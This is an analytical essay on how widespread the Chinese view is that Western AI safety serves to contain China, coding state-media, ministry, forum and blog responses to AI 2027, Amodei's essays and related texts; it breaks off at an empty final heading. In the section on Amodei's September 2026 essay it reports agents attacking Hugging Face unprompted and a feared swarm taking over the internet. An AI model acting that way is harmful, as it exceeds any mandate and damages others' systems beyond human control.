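# How common is the view in China that Western AI safety is a means of containment?

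## What counts as a containment reading, and who is speaking

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, whether through misuse or loss of human control. Many of its best-known advocates work in American and British companies, universities and institutes, and some Chinese commentators suspect that their warnings serve to hold China back. Examples of this suspicion are easy to find, but it is much harder to establish how common it is among Chinese officials, analysts, journalists and engineers, because the evidence is usually a quotation or an editorial, which shows only that somebody published the view.

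News coverage from 14 September 2026 shows how a quotation can mislead readers about who is speaking. Two days earlier Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, had published an essay calling for slower development of the most capable models. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) reported that an editorial in Global Times, a state-backed tabloid, had said the essay was really a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China. On the same day Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, attributed almost the same phrase to "Beijing" in the title, which most readers will take to mean the government. The Foreign Ministry did respond that day, but according to the Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026), it objected more narrowly to Amodei's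 call for the United States to curb China's AI capabilities. None of this coverage indicates how many people in China agreed with the tabloid or the ministry.

### Five codes

A containment reading is an interpretation of Western AI safety talk as intended to hold back China's AI development, or as having that effect. Plenty of hostile Chinese comment on American AI companies doesn't fit that definition, so anyone counting containment readings has to sort passages by what the speaker asserts. Five codes cover most cases. The example sentences in the table are invented.

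| Code | What the speaker asserts | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Pretext claim | Safety is a cover for holding China back | "They are not afraid of AI, they are afraid of Chinese AI." |
| Lock-in claim | Whatever the motive, the proposed rules would fix a US lead in place | "The worry may be honest, but if everyone freezes today, America stays in front." |
| Objection to attached measures | Export controls or similar steps that come with the proposal are wrong | "Nobody can ask us to cooperate on testing and cut off our chips in the same breath." |
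| Commercial-motive claim | The warnings serve a company's profits or market position | "A firm that sells the 'safe' model gains when customers are frightened." |
| Neutral or sympathetic engagement | The risk deserves a report, an argument or a response | "Loss of control could happen in our labs too, and we should test for it." |

Only pretext and lock-in claims count as containment readings. The pretext claim is the stronger form because it denies that the safety concern is sincere. Someone can make a lock-in claim and still believe that Amodei is sincere.

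The easiest way to inflate the count is to include objections to measures attached to safety proposals. In his essay, as Stan reported, Amodei also asked Washington not to sell powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. A Chinese official would object to those requests whether or not he thought advanced AI was dangerous, so his objection is not evidence of his view of the danger. Claims about commercial motives also need separate treatment, because Americans make them constantly and they need not involve China.

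Articles rarely fit a single code. One example is *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026; roughly, "Brake or no brake on AI, they always have to drag China into it"), from Guancha, a Shanghai news and commentary site with a nationalist slant. The article describes Amodei's condition that any slowdown should preserve the lead of the United States and its allies, and his call for tighter limits on chips and model weights (a model's trained numbers). It then cites David Sacks, formerly President Trump's official for AI and cryptocurrency, who said that the companies could slow down on their own if they thought their models dangerous, and that trading some performance for reliability is good business anyway. It also relays a Reuters commentary arguing that AI may already have begun to slip out of control.

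This one article contains an irritated complaint about China's treatment, a claim about commercial motives and a fairly sympathetic account of the risk. Labeling the whole article "hostile" would lose most of that. It makes more sense to categorize each passage separately and record whose claim it is. Here, the remark about good business comes from an American whom the Guancha writer chose to quote. The title is a borderline case, but it fits best as an objection because it complains that Americans bring China into everything without claiming that they invented the danger.

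Omissions should be recorded separately from the five codes. A Chinese website might summarise a Western essay and drop the paragraphs about China. The editor may have feared the censor, wanted a shorter piece, found the paragraphs insulting, or thought that readers cared only about the technology. The omission should therefore not be counted as agreement with the Western author or as a hidden pretext claim. Similarly, when a Chinese scientist discusses loss of control without mentioning containment, the passage counts as engagement with the risk, but the scientist may still distrust American motives.

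### The speakers and their ties to the state

Wagner, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) warn in *China x AI Reference list*, a guide for researchers, that China "is not a monolith" and that sentences of the form "China does X" deserve caution. They add that even the party-state is made up of bodies and people with their own plans. A count of containment readings therefore has to record who spoke and how close that person or outlet is to the leadership.

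The sources closest to the leadership are the leaders' own speeches and the Communist Party's publications. People's Daily is the official newspaper of the party's Central Committee, and Qiushi is the party's theory journal. An authoritative source is one that speaks for the party or state leadership. Articles in these publications differ a good deal in rank, so appearing there does not by itself make a text authoritative. Ministries speak for the government in their own fields. The most important for this subject are the Foreign Ministry, the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency.

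Global Times is a step further from the government's official voice. It belongs to the People's Daily group, publishes in Chinese and English, and has a combative tone that foreign correspondents find very quotable. Its English edition, like the state newspaper China Daily, is written mainly for foreigners. Chinese officials keep some distance from such outlets when it suits them. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *MFA Regular Press Conference* (2026) of 17 July, a Bloomberg reporter asked about a China Daily video on the South China Sea that the Philippines had condemned as offensive. The spokesman, Lin Jian, said it was "not an act of the government" and declined to comment. The state does own China Daily, but if the ministry won't take responsibility for its video, analysts should hesitate before treating a Global Times editorial as Beijing's position.

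*US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the English-language Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who say that Americans for and against a slowdown share the aim of containing China. The article shows what the newspaper wanted foreigners to read and what some experts were willing to say on the record. It is weak evidence of what Chinese experts in general believe, because the reporter chose whom to interview.

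Several think tanks belong to the state outright. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) has ties to the Ministry of State Security. The China Institute of International Studies (CIIS) comes under the Foreign Ministry, and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) is the state's main body for social science research. Their analysts write under their own names and disagree with one another, but within limits that outsiders can only guess at.

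The centres at Tsinghua University in Beijing are somewhat more independent, notably the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Institute for AI International Governance. But the same people move between the university and government, so a Tsinghua essay falls somewhere between private opinion and official policy. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, the leading figures in CnAISDA, a Chinese network for AI safety and development, are Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; Andrew Yao, the country's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; and Xue Lan, an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, adds that senior academics in China often have more influence on policy than their American peers because they sit on government advisory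 bodies, while business leaders are less eager or able to shape the public debate.

The intended reader matters too. In *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, Xiao (2026) argues that China and the United States are starting to converge on the importance of AI safety. Xiao Qian, a deputy director of CISS, wrote the piece in English for the American magazine Foreign Policy ahead of talks between the two governments, and the centre then posted a Chinese translation. On its own, this essay could reasonably be read as diplomacy. But *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* collects warnings that Chinese scientists gave mostly in Chinese and on Chinese platforms, many in speeches with no foreigners present and no promotion abroad. Chinese scholars therefore engage sympathetically with the risk when addressing domestic audiences too.

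Commercial technology media, such as 36Kr and QbitAI, depend on readers and advertising, but they operate under licensing rules and censorship. They and the big portals also republish one another's work. For example, the Guancha article on Amodei also appeared on ifeng, the portal of the broadcaster Phoenix, so a careless researcher would count it twice. The least official sources are forums such as Zhihu, a question-and-answer site popular with engineers and students. Their posts are useful as evidence because users speak only for themselves. However, moderators remove some posts, and the users who post are not a representative sample of engineers, let alone of the public.

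### The words a search will catch

Most attempts to measure opinion in Chinese texts begin with keywords, and the obvious keywords for this subject are all unreliable.

*Anquan* (安全) is the hardest of these terms to translate. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) notes that English separates safety, the prevention of harm in general, from security, which suggests an adversary, while Chinese has one word for both. Sheehan writes "safety/security" wherever the context leaves the meaning open. Official translators have to choose, and their choices vary from line to line. The ministry's bilingual record of the July briefing translates *anquan* as "secure" in one sentence, "security" in another and "safety" in a third. A national standard for generative AI has the word twice in its title. In *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*,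 translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology rendered it once as part of "cybersecurity" and once as "safety". Wagner and colleagues list the same standard as "basic security requirements".

Translating *anquan* as "safety" or "security" can change how a statement sounds. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping asked how *anquan* can be guaranteed when algorithms take part in decisions (People's Daily, 2026, in Chinese). The Chinese Foreign Ministry's English version translates the word as "security". "Safety" would have been at least as good, since Xi had just asked how people should get along with thinking machines. Someone searching the English text for "safety" would miss the line.

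The range of topics the word covers is just as much of a problem. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese political language, found that 2025 standards on "AI safety" (人工智能安全) list 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, many of them about political content. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compared governance texts and found that *anquan* was the most central term on the Chinese side, with "stability", "testing" and "filing" among the terms most closely linked to it. The word is broader still in *guojia anquan* (national security), under which Hellström, in *Security*, lists political, military, economic and cultural security and social stability, with the party's hold on power at the core.

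So a search for "AI" plus *anquan* returns censorship rules, cybersecurity notices and military analysis along with anything on loss of control. If all of that goes into the denominator, containment readings will look very rare. The opposite error is to count complaints about other subjects as containment readings of AI safety. In *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向*, a Tsinghua CISS report, Zhu and Su (2023) argue that the United States, Europe and other developed countries treat writing "soft rules" as a tool for building their own advantage. This is a clear lock-in claim, but it concerns autonomous weapons and other military AI, so it isn't evidence of how Zhu and Su regard a warning from Anthropic.

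*Ezhi* (遏制) means to contain or curb, and it is the standard word for American containment of China. Chinese writers also use it for curbing inflation or an epidemic, so a sentence about "containing" AI risk may express concern about AI rather than suspicion of the West, and a coder has to tell the two apart. The English word is ambiguous too. In Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), "containment" is Suleyman's word for keeping powerful AI under human control, which Axios distinguishes from the Cold War policy toward the Soviet Union. A text that is plainly about containing China may also not be about AI safety. Global Times' *US ‘China AI threat’ narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy* (2025) is about export blacklists and bans on the Chinese model DeepSeek, not about warnings that AI is dangerous.

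Searching only for *ezhi* would also miss many relevant passages. The abstract of *美国对华关系安全化评析* (Ding 2023), a journal article on American policy, uses *daya* (打压), "suppress". Guancha's passage on Amodei's proposals refers to preventing China from narrowing the gap but doesn't use *ezhi*, and Zhu and Su make their point about soft rules without any word for containment.

Official translators render *anquan fanhua* (安全泛化) as "overstretching" the concept of national security. It is used to accuse a government of citing security without good reason. Xi used the phrase in the Shanghai speech, urging countries to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI" (English as quoted by DW). His target was more plausibly trade restrictions than safety research, although the line taken alone looks like a containment reading from the top of the state. *Xi Offers Four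 Observations on AI Development, Governance* (Qi, 2026) places it under the same point in which Xi called for stronger awareness of risk and for AI that always remains under human control.

The phrase's other uses support that reading. Xinhua's *China warns UK against overstretching national security concept* (2025) uses it in a dispute over a Chinese company's plan to invest in wind turbines in Britain, and Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. overstretching concept of national security* (2026) uses it in a dispute over an American ban on imported humanoid robots. Ding's article applies a close variant, *fan anquanhua* (泛安全化), to American policy toward China in general, including trade and scientific exchange. A coder should count the phrase only where the writer ties it to a warning about the dangers of AI.

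The choice of keywords can determine the result. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, searched Chinese material for the terms for artificial general intelligence, existential risk and alignment, and kept statements that acknowledged extreme risks or threats to safety and security. They found clear concern among Chinese scholars and policymakers, but said that their search was neither systematic nor comprehensive and that they had not set out to describe debates over whether the risks are plausible. Someone who searched for *ezhi* (containment) and kept only the hostile passages could just as sincerely compile a list that suggested hostility instead, and neither list would show how common either view is. A better method is to choose an event, such as the publication of Amodei's essay, collect what Chinese outlets and users published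 about it regardless of the terms they used, and only then code the texts.

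## Chinese coverage of AI 2027 and three other Western essays

Two small studies have used a similar method, starting from Western texts about advanced AI. Neither was designed to count how often people read such texts as a means of containment, but the larger study supports a rough upper limit.

The four Western essays gave Chinese readers much to resent, and anyone inclined to think that American safety talk is about holding China back could have quoted them with little added comment. *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors released in April 2025, is a fictional scenario in which an American company, OpenBrain, races a Chinese one, DeepCent, and Chinese spies steal the weights of American models. *Situational Awareness*, by Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that the United States should sustain its dominance through an AI version of the Manhattan Project.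 *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that rival states may deter one another from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, surveys the dangers of powerful AI, names the Chinese Communist Party as a threat and opposes selling it chips.

### Nine items on AI 2027

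The earlier study is *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, which its authors posted on the forum LessWrong. They searched Chinese news outlets, video platforms, forums, microblogs and personal blogs, and looked for more coverage with Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and summarizes the results. They concentrated on 4 to 7 April 2025, the first days after AI 2027's release, and describe nine items individually.

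| Item | Platform and date (April 2025) | Recorded audience | Treatment of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Doomsday Timeline is Here!", by AI Era | WeChat, Sina Finance and The Paper, 4 April | No figure | Absent from the timeline |
| Question thread | Zhihu, 4 April | 155,480 views | Argued over openly |
| Video walkthrough by 7okis | Bilibili, 5 April | 105 views | Mostly kept |
| Subtitled excerpt of a podcast with two of the authors | Bilibili, 6 April | 844 views | Absent |
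| Post by "AI Fish PhD" | Weibo, 4 April | No figure | Race mentioned briefly |
| Essay by Liu Wei | Personal blog, 4 April | No figure | Discussed at length |
| "AI 2027: A Science Fiction Article" | Juejin, 5 April | 24 views | Kept, including Taiwan |
| Post by Liu Pangpang | Tencent News, 6 April | One like, one comment | Nearly all removed |
| Summary on Yumiok | Personal site, 6 April | No figure | Absent |

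Five of the nine items discuss the race between the United States and China, and four omit it or barely mention it. Liu Pangpang, for example, leaves out DeepCent and the rivalry but keeps a line about China "fully" awakening in mid-2026, and jokes that surely it has already woken up.

The AI Era article had the widest distribution. AI Era (新智元) has millions of followers on WeChat, the messaging app where much Chinese commentary first appears, and it published the article less than a day after *AI 2027* came out. Sina Finance, a large financial portal, then republished it, followed by The Paper, a state-owned news site. The article's timeline has eight entries, from the world's most expensive AI in late 2025 to an AI called Agent-5 consolidating power in December 2027. In the original scenario, China recognizes the importance of advanced AI in mid-2026, but AI Era's timeline skips from early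 2026 to late 2026. The article ends with criticism of the forecast as unscientific or unrealistic, quoting two Americans, Ali Farhadi and Kevin Roose.

Writers elsewhere who disliked *AI 2027* also mostly had reasons unrelated to China. Liu Pangpang called it scaremongering but worth reading. Liu Wei thought the forecasters had overlooked limits on energy and data. Outside the Zhihu thread, the researchers report no writer who accused the forecasters of using safety to hold China back.

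The Zhihu thread was much angrier. It was about a former OpenAI researcher's predictions and had at least 36 answers by 7 April, when Zhihu added it to its trending posts and locked it. Users repeatedly complained of anti-China bias. One called the report "full of anti-China sentiments" and asked why former OpenAI people would hate China when Chinese immigrants, by the user's figure, make up 28% of the company. Some users wanted the government to "reunite with Taiwan" or take a harder line on the United States.

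This is the best evidence in either study for widespread suspicion, but most of the answers the researchers describe don't go as far as treating AI safety as a means of containment, because a user can resent China's portrayal as the villain and still think the danger is real. Hu Yiming placed the report in an "AGI Manhattan Consensus" around OpenAI (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most intellectual work). Hu criticised the report's hostility to China, especially over semiconductor controls, which is an objection to measures attached to the safety argument. But Hu also made arguments about safety itself, questioning the report's assumptions about how hard it is to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend and warning against developing AGI behind closed doors.

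Two other users, Trisimo Cui Simo and Zhao Ling, came closer to a pretext claim. They dismissed the forecast as "semi-science fiction" and suggested that it may have been meant to influence American policy. This fits the definition if they meant that the forecast exaggerated to get chip controls tightened, but not if they meant that it did so to get American companies regulated. Another user, Arima Kana, remained critical but took the forecast more seriously because Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had held up.

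The researchers did not tally the answers, so "recurring" cannot be converted into a percentage. The nine items are also less independent than they look. Several writers say *AI 2027* has 76 pages, when it has 71, and the researchers infer that they copied from one another. AI Era is a likely source of the error because it put the wrong number in its headline. If other writers worked from AI Era's summary, some may have left out China only because the summary did.

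### Sixty-one sources on four essays

A year later, a larger study, *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026), analysed 61 mainland Chinese sources on the four essays and reported percentages. Calvin Duff, a British diplomat, did the work on sabbatical as a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. He had trained for two years in Cantonese and written Chinese before a posting to Hong Kong.

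| Essay | Chinese sources | Likely total readership | Share mentioning US-China competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | 13 | Hundreds of thousands | Not reported separately |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | 6 | Hundreds of thousands | Not reported separately |
| *AI 2027* | Over 20 | Over 1 million | 60% |
| *The Adolescence of Technology* | Over 20 | Over 1 million | 18% |
| All four | 61 | | 43% |

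Most sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and six had more than 100,000. The liveliest discussions were again on Zhihu, where threads on *AI 2027* had nearly 200,000 views and threads on Amodei's essay had nearly 280,000. These are respectable numbers for long technical essays, but China has more than a billion internet users, so the readers are a small and unusual group.

Duff classed 85% of the sources as neutral, meaning they took no position on the essay's content. Some were warm. AI Era, for example, described Amodei as "gentle and elegant", despite his support for chip controls.

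The 85% of sources that were neutral must be 52 of the 61, because no other count rounds to 85%. A writer who makes a pretext or lock-in claim in his own voice has taken a position on the essay, so his article must be among the other nine. Openly stated containment readings therefore appear in at most nine of the 61 sources, or about 15%.

This figure is an upper limit, and the true share in the sample is probably well below it. The nine presumably include some writers who agreed with an essay and others who thought it was bad forecasting. Duff quotes a Zhihu user who plainly sided with Amodei or Kokotajlo, comparing humanity to passengers discussing dinner in a car that is already going over a cliff. Duff gives no example of anyone calling AI safety a pretext for containment, and he concludes that Chinese media had not systematically politicised the essays.

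He slightly overstates the case when he calls the overall pattern "serious, sympathetic engagement". A writer who summarises an essay without taking a position may not sympathise with it, so the 85% is good evidence that overt hostility was rare in this sample but weak evidence that sympathy was common.

The figures on US-China competition need a similar reading. The overall figure of 43% is 26 of the 61 sources. The split between the two most popular essays fits 12 of 20 sources for *AI 2027* and 4 of 22 for *The Adolescence of Technology*. Those totals add up to 61 with the 13 and six sources for the other two essays, though Duff says "over 20" for both of the popular ones, so he may have rounded one of them up. Either way, the gap is large. One reason may be that China is harder to remove from *AI 2027*, where DeepCent is one of the main characters. Amodei sorts his risks into five groups,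 and his warnings about the Chinese government are mostly in the one on seizing power. A thousand-word summary could concentrate on jobs and bioweapons and leave those warnings out. So the lower figure for Amodei's essay doesn't show that writers had become more nervous about China by 2026.

The two studies agree fairly well where they overlap. Five of nine items mentioned the race in April 2025, and about 60% of Duff's sources on the same report did too. This is only modest confirmation, because the samples probably share some articles. Duff had read the LessWrong study and discusses the AI Era timeline himself.

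### How far the 15% ceiling holds

The ceiling depends on Duff's coding. He doesn't mention a second coder or publish his rules for borderline cases, and careful readers could disagree about whether a source "took no position". If five of the 52 neutral sources included a containment reading that he missed or thought too slight to count, the ceiling would rise to 14 of 61, or 23%. A neutral article may also report someone else's containment reading. A journalist who writes that "some experts" see the essay as an attempt to suppress China has taken no position, but readers will still come to suspect this.

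More of the uncertainty comes from the 35 of 61 sources that didn't mention the rivalry between China and the United States, since a writer could hardly accuse an essay of trying to hold China back without mentioning it. At most 15% of all the coverage openly read an essay as containment. If only the 26 sources that mentioned the rivalry are counted, the nine non-neutral sources would make up 35%. That is a generous maximum, because it assumes that all nine brought up the rivalry and read the essay as containment. Duff says that most mentions of the rivalry were in passing.

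The sample is also limited to people who chose to write about these essays. Technology bloggers and AI-focused WeChat accounts make their living by covering the latest news from Silicon Valley, so they have a reason to present it as important. Someone who thinks Amodei is a propagandist may not bother to summarise 19,000 words of his writing. State bodies hardly appear in the sample. Duff found only that The Paper picked up two of the essays and that a state-backed think tank discussed *Superintelligence Strategy*, so his 61 sources can't be used to estimate what party newspapers or government analysts think. Writers in other institutions do ask different questions. A Fudan University analysis of a later Amodei essay, for instance, looks at the commercial interests and political considerations behind Anthropic's positions.

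Forums pose a different problem, because one thread contains many opinions. The LessWrong study's Zhihu thread had at least 36 answers, while the other eight items came from eight authors or accounts. The thread is one ninth of that sample if we count items but more than four fifths if we count contributors, which makes the complaints of bias far more prominent. Duff doesn't say whether he treated a thread as one source or coded its answers separately. If he coded whole threads, dozens of irritated users could count as only one of his nine non-neutral sources, or as none if their thread had mixed answers and he coded it "neutral". His ceiling is therefore much more reliable for articles than for forum comments.

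Counting views instead of items wouldn't solve this. The Zhihu thread accounts for over 99% of the views that the LessWrong researchers recorded, but they had no figures for the AI Era article on any of its three platforms. A view also shows only that somebody opened the page, and thousands of readers may have disagreed with the angry answers.

Despite these limits, the low figure is informative because the essays were so provocative. Aschenbrenner openly wants American dominance, and Amodei openly wants to deny China chips. If a large share of Chinese technology writers regarded AI safety as a pretext, that view should have appeared often in their coverage of these four essays. Few of them stated it publicly, which is evidence against it being the standard view in the technology press, at least up to spring 2026.

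### Why writers left China out

Chinese writers might have seen Western AI safety as a means of containment without saying so. Many of them plainly avoided the subject of China, which lends this possibility some support. Duff's examples range from mild to blatant. One summary of Amodei's essay discusses the misuse of AI "for seizing power" in general terms, although Amodei had written specifically about the Chinese government. A headhunting firm's translation replaces "CCP" (Chinese Communist Party) with "large state entities".

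Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), a large financial news provider, published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay. Duff reports that it omits only the paragraph singling out the party as a threat. But the English version that the brokerage Longport carries under Wallstreetcn's name, *Human civilization faces the most severe test!* (2026), omits more. As quoted and summarised in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the original lists four ways AI could entrench autocracy: autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and strategic decision-making. The Longport version leaves out surveillance, and the cut was careless, since the entry on strategy still refers to "three aforementioned" methods when only two remain.

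The next list ranks the actors that Amodei fears most. The original puts the Chinese Communist Party first, democracies that are competitive in AI second, other autocracies with large data centres third and AI companies fourth. This version omits the first entry, part of which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes. The entry calls China "second only to the United States in AI capabilities" and says that its government "operates a high-tech surveillance state". The list now begins with the democracies, and its introduction says that the order is one of severity, so a reader would conclude that the head of Anthropic worries about the United States and its allies more than anyone else.

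The version drops Amodei's sentence against selling chips, chipmaking tools or data centres to the CCP. But it keeps his comparison of chip sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, his statement that China lags by several years in producing advanced chips, and his view that there is no reason to give "their AI industry" a boost. It also keeps two references to defending Taiwan. Readers learn from the introduction that Amodei wants strict controls on chip exports. Whoever made the cuts, at Wallstreetcn or Longport, removed insults to the party but kept the passages that best support the view that Western AI safety is a means of containment.

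Fear of trouble explains this pattern much better than a lack of space or interest. Nobody who translates a very long essay almost in full deletes one paragraph because readers might find it dull, and "large state entities" is no shorter than "CCP". The LessWrong sample shows signs of this fear too. Liu Wei discussed the theft of American models and the betrayal of China by its own AI, but referred to China as "East Big" (东大), a light disguise. The Juejin author included nearly everything under the label of science fiction, and the researchers think the label made this possible. The Bilibili presenter 7okis kept most of the scenes involving China but skipped the protests against its government. In all these cases, the party's power and reputation were more sensitive than the competition with the United States.

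Both studies suggest that self-censorship was the main cause and that the state probably gave no instructions about these essays. The timing supports this, because AI Era published its version within a day, leaving little time for anyone to issue an order. Coverage also varied between outlets, and a directive would normally have made it more uniform. Readers in China could open the *AI 2027* website without special software, despite its scenes of a coup against the party, and in 2026 Duff found all four essays still accessible.

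Readers of the LessWrong post disagreed about why the site wasn't blocked. One guessed that the censors hadn't seen it. Another pointed out that even popular new sites often take months to be blocked, and that this one might be too obscure ever to be. A third thought the censors might be clever enough to distinguish predicting a disaster from advocating it. Duff's later check makes delay a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show whether the censors overlooked the site or tolerated it. The LessWrong researchers suggested watching for consistent blocking of foreign forecasts, more uniform domestic discussion and an official line, any of which might indicate that Beijing had begun to treat AGI as a matter of national security. In May 2026 Duff still saw no coherent state-led narrative.

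The state may have had influence even though there was no specific order. Chinese editors know they can lose an account over a mistake, so they may leave things out without being told to. From the outside, it is almost impossible to tell an editor's standing rules from a writer's caution. AI Era credited its article to its editorial department and published it before Sina Finance and The Paper carried it, so a single decision probably explains why China was missing from all three versions. Neither study includes interviews with editors, which would be the obvious way to find out how these decisions are made.

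Audience interest probably explains many of the milder omissions. Duff notes that writers and readers in this part of the Chinese internet care more about the next model than about geopolitics. *Situational Awareness* got a second wave of attention about a year after publication because of its author's hedge fund returns. Lack of interest could explain why there are few articles on *Superintelligence Strategy*, but fear of censorship could explain it just as well, since deterrence between the United States and China is both less exciting to these readers and more sensitive.

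A Bilibili uploader subtitled 46 minutes of a three-hour podcast interview with Kokotajlo and his co-author Scott Alexander. The LessWrong researchers suspect an editorial preference because the excerpt omits the sections on the race with China, nationalisation and misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend). But the excerpt consists of the first four sections, and the missing part also includes a harmless discussion of whether superintelligence can transform science, so the uploader may have just stopped there rather than censored anything.

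Some writers may also have cut the passages about China so that their readers would not dismiss the argument. A commenter on the LessWrong post said that the repeated references to China "stealing weights" make *AI 2027* feel like more "China bad" noise and put Chinese readers off its main point. A blogger who found the warning convincing and wanted others to take it seriously would have good reason to drop these passages. The omission would then be a sign of sympathy with the essay, although there is no direct evidence that anyone cut the passages for this reason.

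None of these explanations requires the writers to secretly see Western AI safety as a means of containment, and the most likely one, fear of offending the party, gives them little reason to hide that view. Repeating Amodei's description of the Chinese government is risky in China, but accusing him of wanting to keep China down is much safer. Zhihu users complained freely about anti-China bias, and their thread stayed up during the days that the researchers watched it. Technology writers who held the containment view could have said so with little risk. A few may have kept quiet because a proper rebuttal would have meant quoting what they were rebutting, but that seems unlikely to explain most of the 52 neutral sources.

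The omissions probably had more effect on readers. Those who saw only the cut versions of these essays missed much of what might have offended them, so their calm reaction is weak evidence of how they would respond to the originals. The Zhihu users seem to have read *AI 2027* in English, since the only full Chinese translation that the researchers found had 105 views. Their complaints are therefore better evidence of how Chinese readers respond to the full text.

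## Official and state-media answers to the September 2026 slowdown call

Amodei's next essay, published on Saturday 12 September 2026, did draw replies from state media and the government. Global Times ran a hostile commentary within about a day, and the Foreign Ministry responded on Monday 14 September. Foreign news agencies quoted both, and the two replies were soon taken to represent Chinese opinion as a whole.

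### What Amodei asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, which he feared could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was an incident that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He thought that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

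He proposed three steps. First, Anthropic would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. The company committed to this immediately, regardless of what its rivals did. Second, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify compliance. None of these steps involved halting the training of new models.

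Stan reported that, besides the ban on selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, Amodei asked Washington to crack down on remote access to data centres outside China. He also wanted better protection against the theft of model weights and action against distillation, in which developers train a model on a stronger model's outputs. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his estimate that these steps would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years.

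Amodei also raised the American lead in the safety part of his argument, writing that a coordinated slowdown would buy time for safety work without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". Guancha reported his worry that the United States might restrain itself, believing China would do the same, while China carried on and gained a geopolitical advantage.

A Chinese writer who says that Amodei wants to slow China's AI is therefore paraphrasing him. Even the claim that he wants to lock in an American lead stays close to the text, since he made keeping that lead a condition of slowing down in the near term. The claim that safety is a pretext goes well beyond the text, and anyone who makes it has to explain why Amodei would bind his own company first and ask his American rivals to accept limits as well.

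Some Americans read the essay much as its Chinese critics did. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accused Amodei of agitating for an "AI Cold War", but conceded that he was better on safety than his rivals. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agreed that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thought that Amodei had claimed more about the danger of a Chinese lead than he had shown. The Chinese critics' hostile readings are therefore weak evidence that distrust of AI safety is particular to China, and a poor basis for predicting how the same commentators would respond to a warning that never mentions China.

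### A ministry statement from three days earlier

The worst error in the coverage was Stan's report that the Commerce Ministry had called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan also teased the ministry for treating a chief executive's blog post as White House policy. The ministry had used almost the same words about something else on 9 September, three days before the essay came out.

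On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the American cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai and thought the Chinese government probably knew, according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026). The next day a ministry spokesperson called the advisory "further evidence of Washington's technological hegemony in the AI sector", in the wording of the Global Times report *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026).

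Stan took the line from a Global Times article of 14 September, whose reporters were probably repeating an earlier ministry remark as background. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report on Chinese reactions to Amodei's essay, connects the ministry's remarks to the advisory. The ministry could in principle have repeated them after reading the essay, but the report mentions no second statement.

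The mistake would badly distort a count, because it would attribute to a government ministry a view of AI safety as containment that the statement does not express. In Xinhua's Chinese text, the spokesperson did accuse the United States of acting "in the name of" fighting distillation in order to secure an industrial monopoly. But that alleged pretext is a complaint about copying, not a warning that AI is dangerous. The spokesperson also said that China and the United States should face the risks of AI responsibly, and recalled that their leaders had agreed to hold talks on the subject. Any count of replies to the essay should exclude the statement.

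The same goes for China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026), a 9 September report on the Foreign Ministry's response to the advisory. No China Daily reply to Amodei's essay has come to light. If the newspaper did ignore the essay, that is slight evidence against a coordinated campaign, since a state newspaper for foreigners would have been an obvious place to run one.

Guancha's article on the essay also includes an official remark that a hurried reader would mistake for a reply to Amodei. It quotes Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, opposing attempts to distort the facts and smear China, but she said this on 11 September, the day before he published the essay. Global Times' summary of her remarks connects them to an earlier Anthropic report about alleged China-linked activities.

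### The "Cold War script"

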